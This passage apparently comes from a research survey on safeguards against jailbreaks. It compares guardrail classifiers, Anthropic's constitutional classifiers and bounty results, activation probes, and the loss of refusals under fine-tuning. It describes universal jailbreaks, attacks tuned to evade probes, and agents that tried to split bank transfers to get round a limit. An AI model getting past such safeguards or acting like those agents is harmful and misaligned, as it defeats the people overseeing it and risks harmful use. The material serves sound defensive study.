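|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 15% | 58% |
| With Gradient Cuff | 9% | 35% |
| With GuardReasoner on the prompt | 4% | 6% |

With GuardReasoner, an external classifier, Vicuna was almost as safe as Llama 3, which has stronger safety training. Vicuna with Gradient Cuff, a detector that needs the model to refuse, was still more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 with no detector. These results are good evidence that a strong external classifier can substitute for much of a model's safety training against ordinary attacks. Vicuna still refuses some requests, so the test doesn't show what would happen with a model that never refuses.

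The results were different for the ninth attack, which holds a conversation over several turns and adapts to the model's answers. Without a guardrail, it succeeded over 90% of the time on both models. With GuardReasoner checking the prompt, it still succeeded 92% of the time on Llama 3 and 94% on Vicuna. Gradient Cuff did best against it on Llama 3, where the success rate fell to 64%, but on Vicuna the rate was 93%. Against this attack, a detector that used the model's own refusals gave more protection than the external classifiers, but only on the model with better safety training.

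### False positives, delay and memory

Wang and colleagues measured false positives on 805 ordinary instructions and on 1,000 harmless prompts that look dangerous. Gradient Cuff had the highest rate on the ordinary instructions, at 8.3%. A version of SelfDefend that looks for harmful parts of a request had the highest rate on the dangerous-looking prompts, at 22.1%.

Filters that also read the model's answer wrongly flagged fewer dangerous-looking prompts. WildGuard wrongly flagged over 10% of these prompts when it read only the prompt, but under 5% when it also read the answer. Checking the answer took longer than checking the prompt, and checking the prompt sometimes saved time overall.

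Applying GuardReasoner to the prompt gave the strongest average protection, but also some of the longest delays and the highest memory use. Gradient Cuff was also slow, but it needed almost no extra memory because it reuses the protected model. Most of the other detectors added a delay of no more than half a second.

The survey combines five measures, including attack success, false positives and delay, into one score with equal weights. Prompt Guard ranks first, although 60% of jailbreaks passed it on average. GuardReasoner ranks last when used to check prompts, although the fewest attacks succeeded with it in place. This ranking is of little use to either a developer guarding against help with nerve agents or one running a cheap customer service assistant, because the two would weight the measures very differently.

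Prompt Guard's results also show why scores from different benchmarks should be compared with caution. It flagged every harmless request in Xin and colleagues' test but had one of the lower false positive rates in the survey. The classifier has separate labels for jailbreaks and for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. The teams may have differed on whether to count an injection label as a detection.

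### Safety-trained models scored as detectors

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared safety-trained models and detectors on the same scale. It used recorded conversations in which an attacker approaches a harmful request over several turns, and harmless conversations on the same topics. The point of compliance was the first answer that at least two of three classifiers labelled harmful.

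A guardrail detects an attack at the first turn it flags. For a safety-trained model, the first refusal counts as the detection. The researchers then calculate

lead = turn of compliance − turn of detection

If the first harmful answer comes at turn five and the first refusal at turn four, the lead is 1. A negative lead means the detection came too late. The table gives results for three of the five guardrails on the largest of the three collections.

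| System | Attacks detected | Harmless conversations flagged | Average lead in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 72.6% | 22.4% | −0.53 |
| GuardReasoner | 61.9% | 14.7% | −0.18 |
| SelfDefend | 63.8% | 22.0% | −0.07 |
| Circuit Breaker (safety training) | 84.5% | 9.4% | 0.25 |
| X-Boundary (safety training) | 87.9% | 7.0% | 0.33 |
| TARS (safety training) | 85.4% | 5.9% | 0.38 |
| SafeDream | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |

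The safety-trained models detected more attacks and flagged fewer harmless conversations than any of the guardrails. Yan and colleagues note that such models have a "natural advantage" on false positives because they rarely refuse harmless conversations. The comparison is still fair because users benefit from this advantage.

Other parts of the set-up do favour the trained models. Yan and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5 7B with each safety method, and X-Boundary's training data included multi-turn attacks. The guardrails kept their default settings and judged each turn separately. WildGuard checked only whether answers were harmful, so it had little chance of detecting an attack before the first harmful answer. False positives also accumulate over a conversation: a guardrail with an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each turn would flag about 23% of harmless five-turn conversations.

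The test used recorded conversations, so the attacker couldn't react to a refusal. It also never combined a guardrail with a safety-trained model. The results show which of the two did better alone on these conversations, but not whether the guardrails would catch the 12% to 16% of attacks that the trained models missed.

SafeDream itself combines a refusal signal with other evidence. It reads Qwen's activations along five directions associated with refusal, adds 64 learned features, and turns them into a risk score for each turn. It then adds up the evidence with

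Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

where Λ is the log-odds of the risk score at that turn and κ is its average in harmless conversations. Suppose κ is −2 and four turns have log-odds of −1, −0.5, 0 and 0.5. G then rises to 1, 2.5, 4.5 and 7. With an alarm threshold of 6, the system raises an alarm at the fourth turn, although no single turn had a risk above about 62%. For values somewhat below the threshold, SafeDream also predicts how the conversation might continue with harmful or harmless messages, and raises an early alarm if the two predictions differ enough.

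Without the five refusal-related directions, detection fell from 88.7% to 78.8% and false positives rose from 7.9% to 15.5%. The refusal signal is useful here as part of a larger detector, as it was in AlignTree. SafeDream was trained on conversations from the same collections as the test, but the off-the-shelf guardrails were not, so its lead over them may shrink on new kinds of attack.

### What a block can hide

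Benchmarks that count only harmful outcomes may credit a model when its filter prevented the harm. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, measured attempted violations separately. They gave Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B simulated banking tasks with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger transfers to avoid the limit. The prompts were ordinary requests, some ambiguous or urgent, not jailbreaks.

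Each model received the same prompts in three settings. In the first, it could only write text. In the second, it could make transfers, and the system recorded violations without stopping them. In the third, the system blocked forbidden transfers. Llama 3.1 never recommended a violation in the text-only setting. On tasks that required some arithmetic, however, it attempted violations in 82% of cases when the system blocked them and completed violations in 41% of cases when the system allowed them.

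Blocking cannot explain the difference, because the two figures come from separate runs and nothing blocked the transfers in the runs with 41%. Yu and colleagues nevertheless attribute the difference to blocking, and write that the environment suppressed nearly half of the unsafe intentions. The model may instead have behaved differently in the two settings. In the paper's example, it attempted one transfer of $2,000 in the setting with blocking and made two transfers of $1,000 in the setting without it.

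The system stopped every attempt counted in the 82%, so a tester who looked only at completed transfers would have missed them all. In the same way, a jailbreak filter that blocks nearly every harmful request can hide that the model itself is weakly trained.

It is less clear whether the attempts reveal an inclination to break rules. Llama 3.1 also attempted or completed violations in 63% of the baseline cases, and some failures on the arithmetic tasks may have been mistakes about the amount. The study covers one simple task and two fairly old models, but it shows that refusals in text are poor evidence of what a model will do once it can act.

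### Comparing company services with open models

Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index for current models on December 1. The index combines five evaluations of harmful and harmless requests, one of which applies common jailbreak techniques. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers, with more weight on refusals. The index covers harms that are almost universally condemned and leaves out matters of judgment such as bias.

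Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services, which may include external filters, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. It aims to reproduce what a motivated attacker would face, which makes sense because anyone who downloads an open model can leave out the recommended filter.

Benchmark scores for models and filters tested together can't show which model has better safety training. Suppose a company's service receives 100 harmful requests, and its input filter blocks 60. The model refuses 35 of the other 40 and gives harmful answers to 5, so the service refuses 95% of the requests. Without the filter, the model might refuse anywhere from 35% to 95%, because nobody knows how it would have responded to the 60 blocked requests. An open model that refuses 80% without a filter could therefore have better or worse safety training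 than the company's model.

The launch article separates refusals by the API, the interface through which developers use the service, from refusals by the model. This helps, but how much depends on whether the filter checks inputs or outputs. If an output filter blocked the 60 requests because the model's answers were harmful, the model's own refusal rate across all 100 requests would be 35%. If an input filter blocked them, that rate remains uncertain. The model's 88% refusal rate on the other 40 requests is not a reliable estimate for all 100, because the filter may have left the model with unusually difficult requests.

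A company's service also loses points on the harmless half of the score when its filter blocks a harmless request. Open models run without a filter, so they avoid this penalty. The unequal conditions can therefore favour proprietary models on harmful requests and open models on harmless ones, and the net effect depends on the filter.

In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. Identical conditions make the comparison between products fairer, but they don't show how much of a product's resistance comes from the model rather than its filters. Only the developer of a closed model can switch off the filters to find out.

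## Human red-teaming of classifier systems

In human red-teaming, people attack a live system to find its weaknesses, and they can change their approach after each failure. Most benchmarks replay fixed jailbreaks, so they don't test detectors against attackers who adapt. Anthropic has had hundreds of people attack Claude models guarded by classifiers, mostly for cash prizes. The results are the best evidence that detectors can provide most of a system's protection against skilled attackers, but these models had also learned to refuse.

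### How a bounty measures failure

Participants in a bounty programme get access to the guarded model and a list of target questions, and they are paid more for a jailbreak that gets the model to answer more of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) used ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous in themselves. The top prize was $15,000.

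A participant's answer counts only if it contains enough useful detail. To set the standard, the researchers put each question to a helpful-only model, which was trained to be helpful but not to refuse. One language model turns the helpful-only model's answers into a rubric, a list of facts that a good answer would contain, and another gives the participant's answer points for each fact it includes. If the helpful-only model averages 10 points out of 12, the participant's answer needs at least 5.

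The follow-up paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, uses eight questions. It defines a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets successful answers to more than five of them. Because some campaigns were much larger than others, the main measure is

rate = 1,000 × high-risk vulnerabilities ÷ attempts

Thirteen vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts is a rate of 0.0187 per thousand attempts. This is very different from an attack success rate, because a vulnerability is a method that works on at least six questions, and a participant may make thousands of attempts while developing one.

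The bounties reward universal jailbreaks because a non-expert making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a process in which every step must succeed, and assume a 95% chance of success per step with a helpful-only model. With the guarded model, they assume that an attacker gets a full answer for 60% of steps and half the detail for the rest, which lowers the chance of success on those steps to 50%. The average chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. The guarded model makes success about 36,000 times less likely over 50 steps, but only about three times less likely over five. They also assume the steps are independent, although a real person could ask again after a mistake.

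### Classifiers trained from a written constitution

The classifiers learn from a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. It permits explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A helpful-only model writes prompts and answers for each category, and the developers add translations, paraphrases and versions in the style of known jailbreaks. When the policy changes, they can edit the list and generate new training data without modifying the protected model.

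One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the answer. The output classifier rescores the answer after every token, so the system can stop it partway through. In an automated test of a later version, harmful material appeared before the stop in about 1% of jailbreak attempts.

Sharma and colleagues found that a model trained only to predict text was a better starting point for a classifier than one that had also gone through safety training. They suggest that safety training gives a model its own broad idea of harm, which can conflict with the classifier's written rules, called a constitution. For instance, a model might learn to treat all talk of explosives as harmful when the constitution restricts only chemical weapons. Developers therefore have some reason not to build an external classifier on a model's existing refusals.

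In the first bounty, classifiers fine-tuned from Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded that same model. An estimated 183 active participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417) on it. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail of the helpful-only model's answers, and none contained fully detailed answers to more than five. The researchers think the best reports mainly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

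However, this prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. An improved version used smaller classifiers, based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained on rules about chemical weapons. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, it raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Mistaken refusals were concentrated among people asking about chemistry. In a set of harmless chemistry conversations, Claude refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%. The classifiers also flagged 26% of very difficult chemistry questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set.

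Anthropic then opened a guarded model to the public for a week in February 2025. According to Anthropic's web article on the classifiers (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded on all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to attack than a live service would be, because an automatic grader gave quick feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week.

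### How much Claude's own refusals mattered

Cunningham and colleagues cite the earlier paper as showing that classifier robustness is the "primary determinant" of the whole system's robustness. If so, a developer could perhaps do without the model's own refusals. The main evidence is a test in which Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the bounty prompts on different combinations of safeguards. The table shows the attack success rates.

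| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No classifier | Input classifier | Both classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without safety training | about 16% | not reported | not reported |
| With safety training | about 14% | 2% | 0.5% |

Safety training prevented only about an eighth of the successes, while the two classifiers prevented 96% of the rest. But the prompts came from people attacking a model that had both safeguards, who had every reason to word their requests so that Claude wouldn't refuse. Most of the prompts failed even on the model without safety training, which the researchers attributed to participants changing the meaning of the questions to get past the safeguards. Such prompts are weak evidence of how often safety training stops a plain request.

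These classifiers were the strict prototype that refused 44% of ordinary traffic. An improved set did even better on the same prompts and refused about 1.7% of ordinary traffic, but participants never had the chance to attack it.

The results don't include classifiers around a model without safety training, the combination that matters most for replacement. The other results do limit what its success rate could be, if we assume that every prompt that worked on the model with safety training would also work on the one without it, and that the classifiers would block the same prompts in both cases. Safety training then stopped about 2% of all prompts (16% minus 14%). Without it, the success rate with classifiers would stay at 0.5% if they caught all of these prompts and rise to 2.5% if they missed them all.

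So safety training may have added no protection beyond the classifiers, or it may have stopped four-fifths of the attacks that got past them. Even 2.5% is much lower than the 14% for safety training alone, so for these prompts, at least, the classifiers would have been the better safeguard to keep.

A second test used automatically generated jailbreaks, including many of the most effective ones known. Sharma and colleagues kept only those that worked on a helpful-only model. Without classifiers, 86% of them worked on a newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so safety training alone stopped about 14%. With classifiers, 4.4% worked. By the same reasoning, between 4.4% and about 18% would work against classifiers without safety training. That range is wide enough to matter to a developer considering leaving out the model's refusals.

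Both tests support the claim that classifiers do more than safety training against skilled attackers. Cunningham and colleagues use this claim to justify comparing classifiers that guard different models. Justifying that comparison would require testing the same classifiers on several models, which the earlier paper doesn't do. A more capable model might follow disguised requests that a weaker one can't, and Wei and colleagues proposed "safety-capability parity" to address this concern.

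### The exchange classifier and the cascade

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate input and output classifiers with a single exchange classifier to catch answers that look harmless when read without the prompt. It first checks the prompt, then keeps checking the prompt and answer together as the model writes.

Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and 2 in the exchange classifier in 226,000. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the participants' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. But the safeguards cost 50% more to run with the exchange classifier, because a larger classifier had to read the answers.

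A cascade reduces the computation required. A small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier, which decides whether to block them. The first classifier can produce many false positives because each one only adds some computation. Misses are more serious because the second classifier never receives the exchanges that the first one lets through. The researchers therefore set the first cut-off low enough to flag the vast majority of their own attack examples.

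The first classifier cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the second classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

More than three-quarters of that goes on the first stage, so the obvious next step was to make the first stage almost free.

### A probe on the protected model

Google has also developed activation probes for its Gemini models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) presents them as a promising way to avoid the delay and cost of the separate text-reading monitors that are now standard for frontier models.

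Anthropic's probe is linear, like the simple probes described earlier. At each token t, it estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

p = σ(W·ψ + b)

ψ is the list of the model's activations at that token, from all layers. W holds one learned weight for each activation, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the total, called the logit z, into a probability. A positive logit means a probability above 50%.

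The calculation takes very little compute because the protected model has already produced the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it needs about 377,000 operations per token for a model with 27 billion parameters. An external classifier with only 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

Training the probe is harder, because each training example has one label for the whole exchange, while the probe must score every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to give dangerous instructions. The paragraph appears once with the label "harmful" and once with the label "harmless". An ordinary loss function would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful.

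The researchers' solution is to give more weight to tokens where the probe already suspects harm. They first average the logits over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag, and write the average as z̄. The loss for an exchange is then

L = Σ wₜ × lossₜ, with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) ÷ Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

where lossₜ is the usual penalty for a wrong prediction at token t, the sum in the denominator runs over all positions s, and τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how concentrated the weights are.

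If three positions have averaged logits of −4, −4 and 3, the third gets 99.8% of the weight. If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right about that position, and the penalty for treating the earlier text as harmless is tiny. If the exchange is harmless, nearly all the weight is on a confident mistake, and the penalty is large. This weighting suits a system in which a single flag can end an answer. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) addresses the same problem through the training data, so that the probe learns where in an interaction the harm occurs.

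The Anthropic team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The attack success rate was about 1.4%, lower than with the cascade's first-stage classifier and almost as low as with its second. The team had set all three detectors to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. But the probe had more false positives on harmless scientific requests, and the people who made the attacks had never faced it.

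Such a probe may be too inaccurate to block requests on its own. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* notes that probes alone are known to perform worse than language-model classifiers, so developers often add one of these classifiers as a second stage.

### Combining the probe with an external classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that the probe and an external classifier work better together than two external classifiers do, which is its most important finding on the question of independence. All three detectors were trained on the same kind of data. The researchers ranked red-teaming exchanges by each detector's score and compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was lower between the probe and the better external classifier than between the two external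 classifiers.

They then took a weighted average of two detectors' logits:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

At the same refusal rate on WildChat, averaging the probe with the better external classifier gave the lowest attack success of any pair, much lower than either detector achieved alone. Averaging the two external classifiers helped only modestly.

The final system averages the two detectors' logits, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the external classifier, so a strong signal from one can outweigh a weak opposing signal from the other. If the probe's logit is 3 and the classifier's is −1, the weighted average is 0.55 × 3 − 0.45 × 1 = 1.2. With a hypothetical cut-off of 1, the system would block the exchange, although the external classifier alone would have let it through.

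The researchers chose the best α for each pair on the same exchanges they used to measure success, which makes all the pairs look somewhat better than they are. This probably matters little for the winning pair, since equal weights did nearly as well.

A low rank correlation between two detectors is also only indirect evidence of a low r in the earlier joint-failure formula, because they could rank most attacks differently and still miss the same few. The improvement from averaging is more convincing because it measures the combined detector's errors.

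It is less clear why the probe helps. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* suggests that the probe and the external classifier each detect things the other can't. But the two external classifiers were fine-tuned language models, so perhaps any detector of a different design would have helped. Yang's hand-written rules, which had no access to any model's activations, improved a group of AI judges more than another judge did.

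Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because manipulating a model's internal representations is harder than manipulating its answer. That may hold for attackers who can't see the activations. But in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests on an open model, a simple probe caught none of the prompts that an attack had adapted to evade it.

### Reading harm rather than refusal

The probe reads the protected model's activations, but it is not refusal-based in the way Gradient Cuff is. Its labels mark whether an exchange is harmful, and the data-generation procedure filters out accidental refusals, so the probe learned largely from harmful exchanges in which a model complied. It also did well in a test that counted an attack as successful only if Claude gave a harmful answer. A probe that responded only to an approaching refusal should miss many of those successful attacks.

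Claude Sonnet 4 had safety training, so the probe may also use some remaining tendency to refuse. Running the same probe design on a helpful-only version of the model would show how much the probe depends on safety training. The paper's correlations are between detectors, so they don't measure how often the probe misses the same attacks that Claude fails to refuse.

*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Anthropic method that records whether a request was harmful separately from whether Claude refused it. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. A harmful request that Claude answered can therefore still be flagged. On Claude Fable 5, the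 method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. But it relies on the judgment of the model that has just answered, so a request whose harm Claude doesn't recognise may get past both its refusals and its self-assessment.

### Four systems compared

In the final system, the probe screens all traffic and passes about 5.5% to an external classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The combined score then determines the outcome. The probe uses almost no compute, so the system uses about 0.055 on the scale where the earlier cascade used 0.43, or roughly an eighth as much. The table compares it with the earlier systems, and the compute column is scaled so that the first system's safeguards equal 100.

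| System | Guarded model | Vulnerabilities / attempts | Rate per thousand | Compute | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 / 695,000 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 226,000 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 / 569,000 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

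The cost of running the classifiers has clearly fallen. Anthropic estimates that the last system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. In a month of scoring real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system had a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000. That is much lower than the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but slightly higher than the rates for the previous two systems. Some of the refused requests may have been harmful, so the false positive rate could be lower.

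The evidence for greater robustness is weaker because the counts are small. If the first and last systems were equally vulnerable, and people found vulnerabilities independently, the last system would have one or none of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two systems about 15% of the time by chance. The three later systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the first. A difference at least that large in favour of the later systems would occur by chance about 5% of the time. The later designs are therefore fairly likely to be better than the first, but these data aren't enough to rank the later designs against each other.

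Besides having different classifiers, the last two systems guarded different models and faced a revised bounty. Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and rubrics to practise on, and moved more of the prize money to attacks that answered many questions. These changes probably made participants more effective, which would make the later systems look worse than they are. Guarding a stronger model could raise or lower the rate.

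The paper reports that no one found a universal jailbreak in the last bounty, on the grounds that nobody got all eight answers at half the detail of an unguarded model. But elsewhere it defines a universal jailbreak as one that works on a majority of the target questions. The single high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find, meets that definition.

All the bounties concerned weapons. The constitution can define such content fairly clearly, and a company may accept blocking some legitimate chemistry to keep it out. Cybersecurity is probably harder because attackers and defenders often need the same information. The low refusal rates may not carry over to a classifier that also has to cover subjects like this.

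The failure rates also depend on who is attacking. Experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks in the two-stage cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how testers from the American and British AI security institutes had already found such jailbreaks in several earlier versions. Anthropic gave these testers much more help than it gave bounty participants, including versions of the models with and without safeguards, internal documents and live classifier scores, so they could tell whether a change to a prompt had brought them closer to success. One of their findings led the company to restructure the safeguards.

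Automated attackers may now find weaknesses that human bounty testers miss. In a bounty on biosecurity classifiers, people spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a severe jailbreak for only one of eight questions, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (智东西, 2026). Anthropic's automated tester, Anvil, found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 biosecurity comparisons and tied in the other.

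## Tests on models that are fine-tuned, extended or run by others

Anthropic controls Claude and the classifiers around it, but many companies build on models that someone else trained. They fine-tune a model (train it further on examples of their own task), give it tools or images to work with, or download its weights and run it themselves. They can lose a safeguard at any of these steps. Fine-tuning changes the weights that produce refusals, even if the new examples are harmless. It doesn't change an external classifier, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can leave the classifier out.

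### How harmless training weakens refusals

*Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning* measured the effect on agents. The researchers trained models on ordinary examples of browsing the web or solving tasks with code, then gave them harmful tasks, such as buying illegal goods on a simulated website or deleting critical system files. The table gives percentages for these harmful tasks before and after training.

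| Model and type of task | Completed before | Completed after | Refused before | Refused after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, web | 23.8 | 61.9 | 31.8 | 7.9 |
| GLM-4 9B, web | 27.0 | 54.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, web | 14.3 | 57.1 | 3.2 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, code | 43.4 | 66.1 | 15.2 | 2.6 |
| GLM-4 9B, code | 63.3 | 72.4 | 13.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, code | 58.3 | 86.0 | 6.0 | 3.1 |
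| GPT-4o-mini, code | 30.1 | 42.0 | 40.1 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.2 | 77.8 | 19.9 | 3.2 |

Models completed more harmful tasks in all eight cases, but not always because they refused less. Qwen refused more of the web tasks after training and still completed four times as many, probably because it had become better at using websites. The fall in Llama's refusals is clearer evidence of damage to safety training. Before fine-tuning, every refusal it gave on the web tasks began with "I cannot". The training examples always begin by doing the task, so they change the model's predictions for the first few words, where safety training has most of its effect.

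The damage varies a lot between models. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public derivatives of Llama 3.2 1B with Meta's safety-trained version. Apart from the base model, which never had that safety training, the derivatives scored between 14 points worse and 6 points better on safety. One derivative whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 2 points worse, so the score may not be very sensitive to refusals.

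### Restoring refusals with a prefix

If fine-tuning mostly damages the opening words of a model's answers, a developer can try to supply better ones. The agent researchers first made the fine-tuned Llama begin every answer with "I can't". It then refused all the harmful web tasks, but its success rate on harmless ones fell from 22% to 10%.

Their method, PING, looks for an opening that leaves the model free to go either way. GPT-4o proposes several candidate sentences, and the system tries each on a few tasks and computes

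score = share of harmless tasks accepted + share of harmful tasks refused

GPT-4o then bases its next proposals on the best candidates. For Gemini, the best sentence was "As a prudent and ethical assistant, I will avoid the potential risk." The researchers couldn't control how the closed models began their answers, so for these models they added the sentence to the end of the user's prompt.

The paper compares PING with two external classifiers on the code tasks. Llama Guard 3 read the start of each task, and WildGuard also read the agent's first response. The table shows the percentage of harmful tasks refused.

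| Model | No safeguard | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard | PING | PING and Llama Guard 3 | PING and WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.6 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 35.6 | 38.8 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3.1 | 11.1 | 32.6 | 29.9 | 32.5 | 38.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1.5 | 10.7 | 31.8 | 63.5 | 66.2 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 37.0 | 38.4 | 53.0 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 75.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2 | 11.8 | 26.9 | 69.5 | 71.8 | 80.8 |

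PING did better than either classifier on every model except Qwen, where WildGuard was slightly ahead. Adding WildGuard to PING raised refusals by another 5.3 points on average, without reducing success on harmless tasks.

Combining PING with WildGuard helps, but the two overlap. The classifiers' figures appear to include the agent's own refusals, since Llama Guard 3 read the same tasks each time but its figure was much higher for GPT-4o-mini. If so, WildGuard added about 22 points to agents without PING, four times what it added to agents with PING. On GLM, PING reduced WildGuard's contribution from 30 points to 0.2. On Gemini, however, WildGuard caught 37% of the tasks that PING missed, a larger share than it caught without PING. Part of the overlap may come from the set-up, because WildGuard could rate an answer as safer when it opens with a promise to behave.

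Even with both safeguards, the Llama and Qwen agents failed to refuse about 61% of harmful code tasks. These were plain requests, not jailbreaks.

### Keeping refusals during fine-tuning

A developer can also try to prevent the loss by mixing safety examples into the new training data. Companies rarely publish the examples from their original safety training, so *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model write substitutes. The model writes requests on safety topics and answers them. Filters discard repetitive, garbled or irrelevant requests, and a guard model picks out unsafe answers, which the system rewrites. The resulting examples make up 10% of the fine-tuning data.

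The table shows the percentage of harmful answers after fine-tuning, averaged over four sets of test prompts and five tasks in mathematics, language and medicine.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 13.68 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 0.50 |

GR-SAP can leave a model safer than it was originally. Llama gave harmful answers to 10.5% of one set of jailbreaks before fine-tuning, 22.9% after ordinary training in mathematics, and under 1% after training with GR-SAP. Most of Llama's improvement came from rewriting unsafe answers. When Fang and colleagues discarded those answers instead, the average rate of harmful answers was 4.99%. An external classifier can therefore strengthen built-in refusals during training by finding requests that the model answers unsafely.

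The choice and amount of data matter. Mixing in BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, raised Llama's average to 31.6%. Tripling the share of GR-SAP data to 30% made Llama more vulnerable to jailbreaks again. Accuracy on the new tasks mostly changed by less than a point, though Mistral lost nine points on a test of pronouns. The study measured only accuracy and harmful answers, so it would not show a rise in over-refusal.

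The way a model was made safe may affect how well its safety survives later fine-tuning. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) started from a Llama 3 8B model with its refusals removed and added safety back through a small update to the weights. Fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations then raised one such model's harmfulness score from 0.09 to 0.83, while Meta's safety-trained version stayed at 0.12. The paper suggests that new training easily overrides a small update, but it does not test this explanation.

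All this assumes that whoever fine-tunes the model wants to keep its refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that attackers who knew about two defences against harmful fine-tuning could reduce refusals to zero.

### Whether detectors still work on the changed model

PING would be unlikely to work if the fine-tuned agents no longer recognised harm. The researchers checked whether they still did, using a probe trained to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. Averaged over the whole text of a harmful web task, the probe's score was positive for all three open models, meaning that it still classed their activations as harmful. At the last token before the answer, the score was negative, but PING made it positive again.

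Larger tests gave similar results. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, trained harmfulness probes on eight chat models and applied them unchanged to 138 fine-tuned versions. The probes still separated harmful from harmless requests in every version, including those that complied with most harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues found that even training a model to accept harmful requests barely changed its internal representation of harm, and they report that their detector, Latent Guard, withstands such training. But Cao and colleagues also found that the signal drifted most for the requests a detector most needs to catch, those the model complied with.

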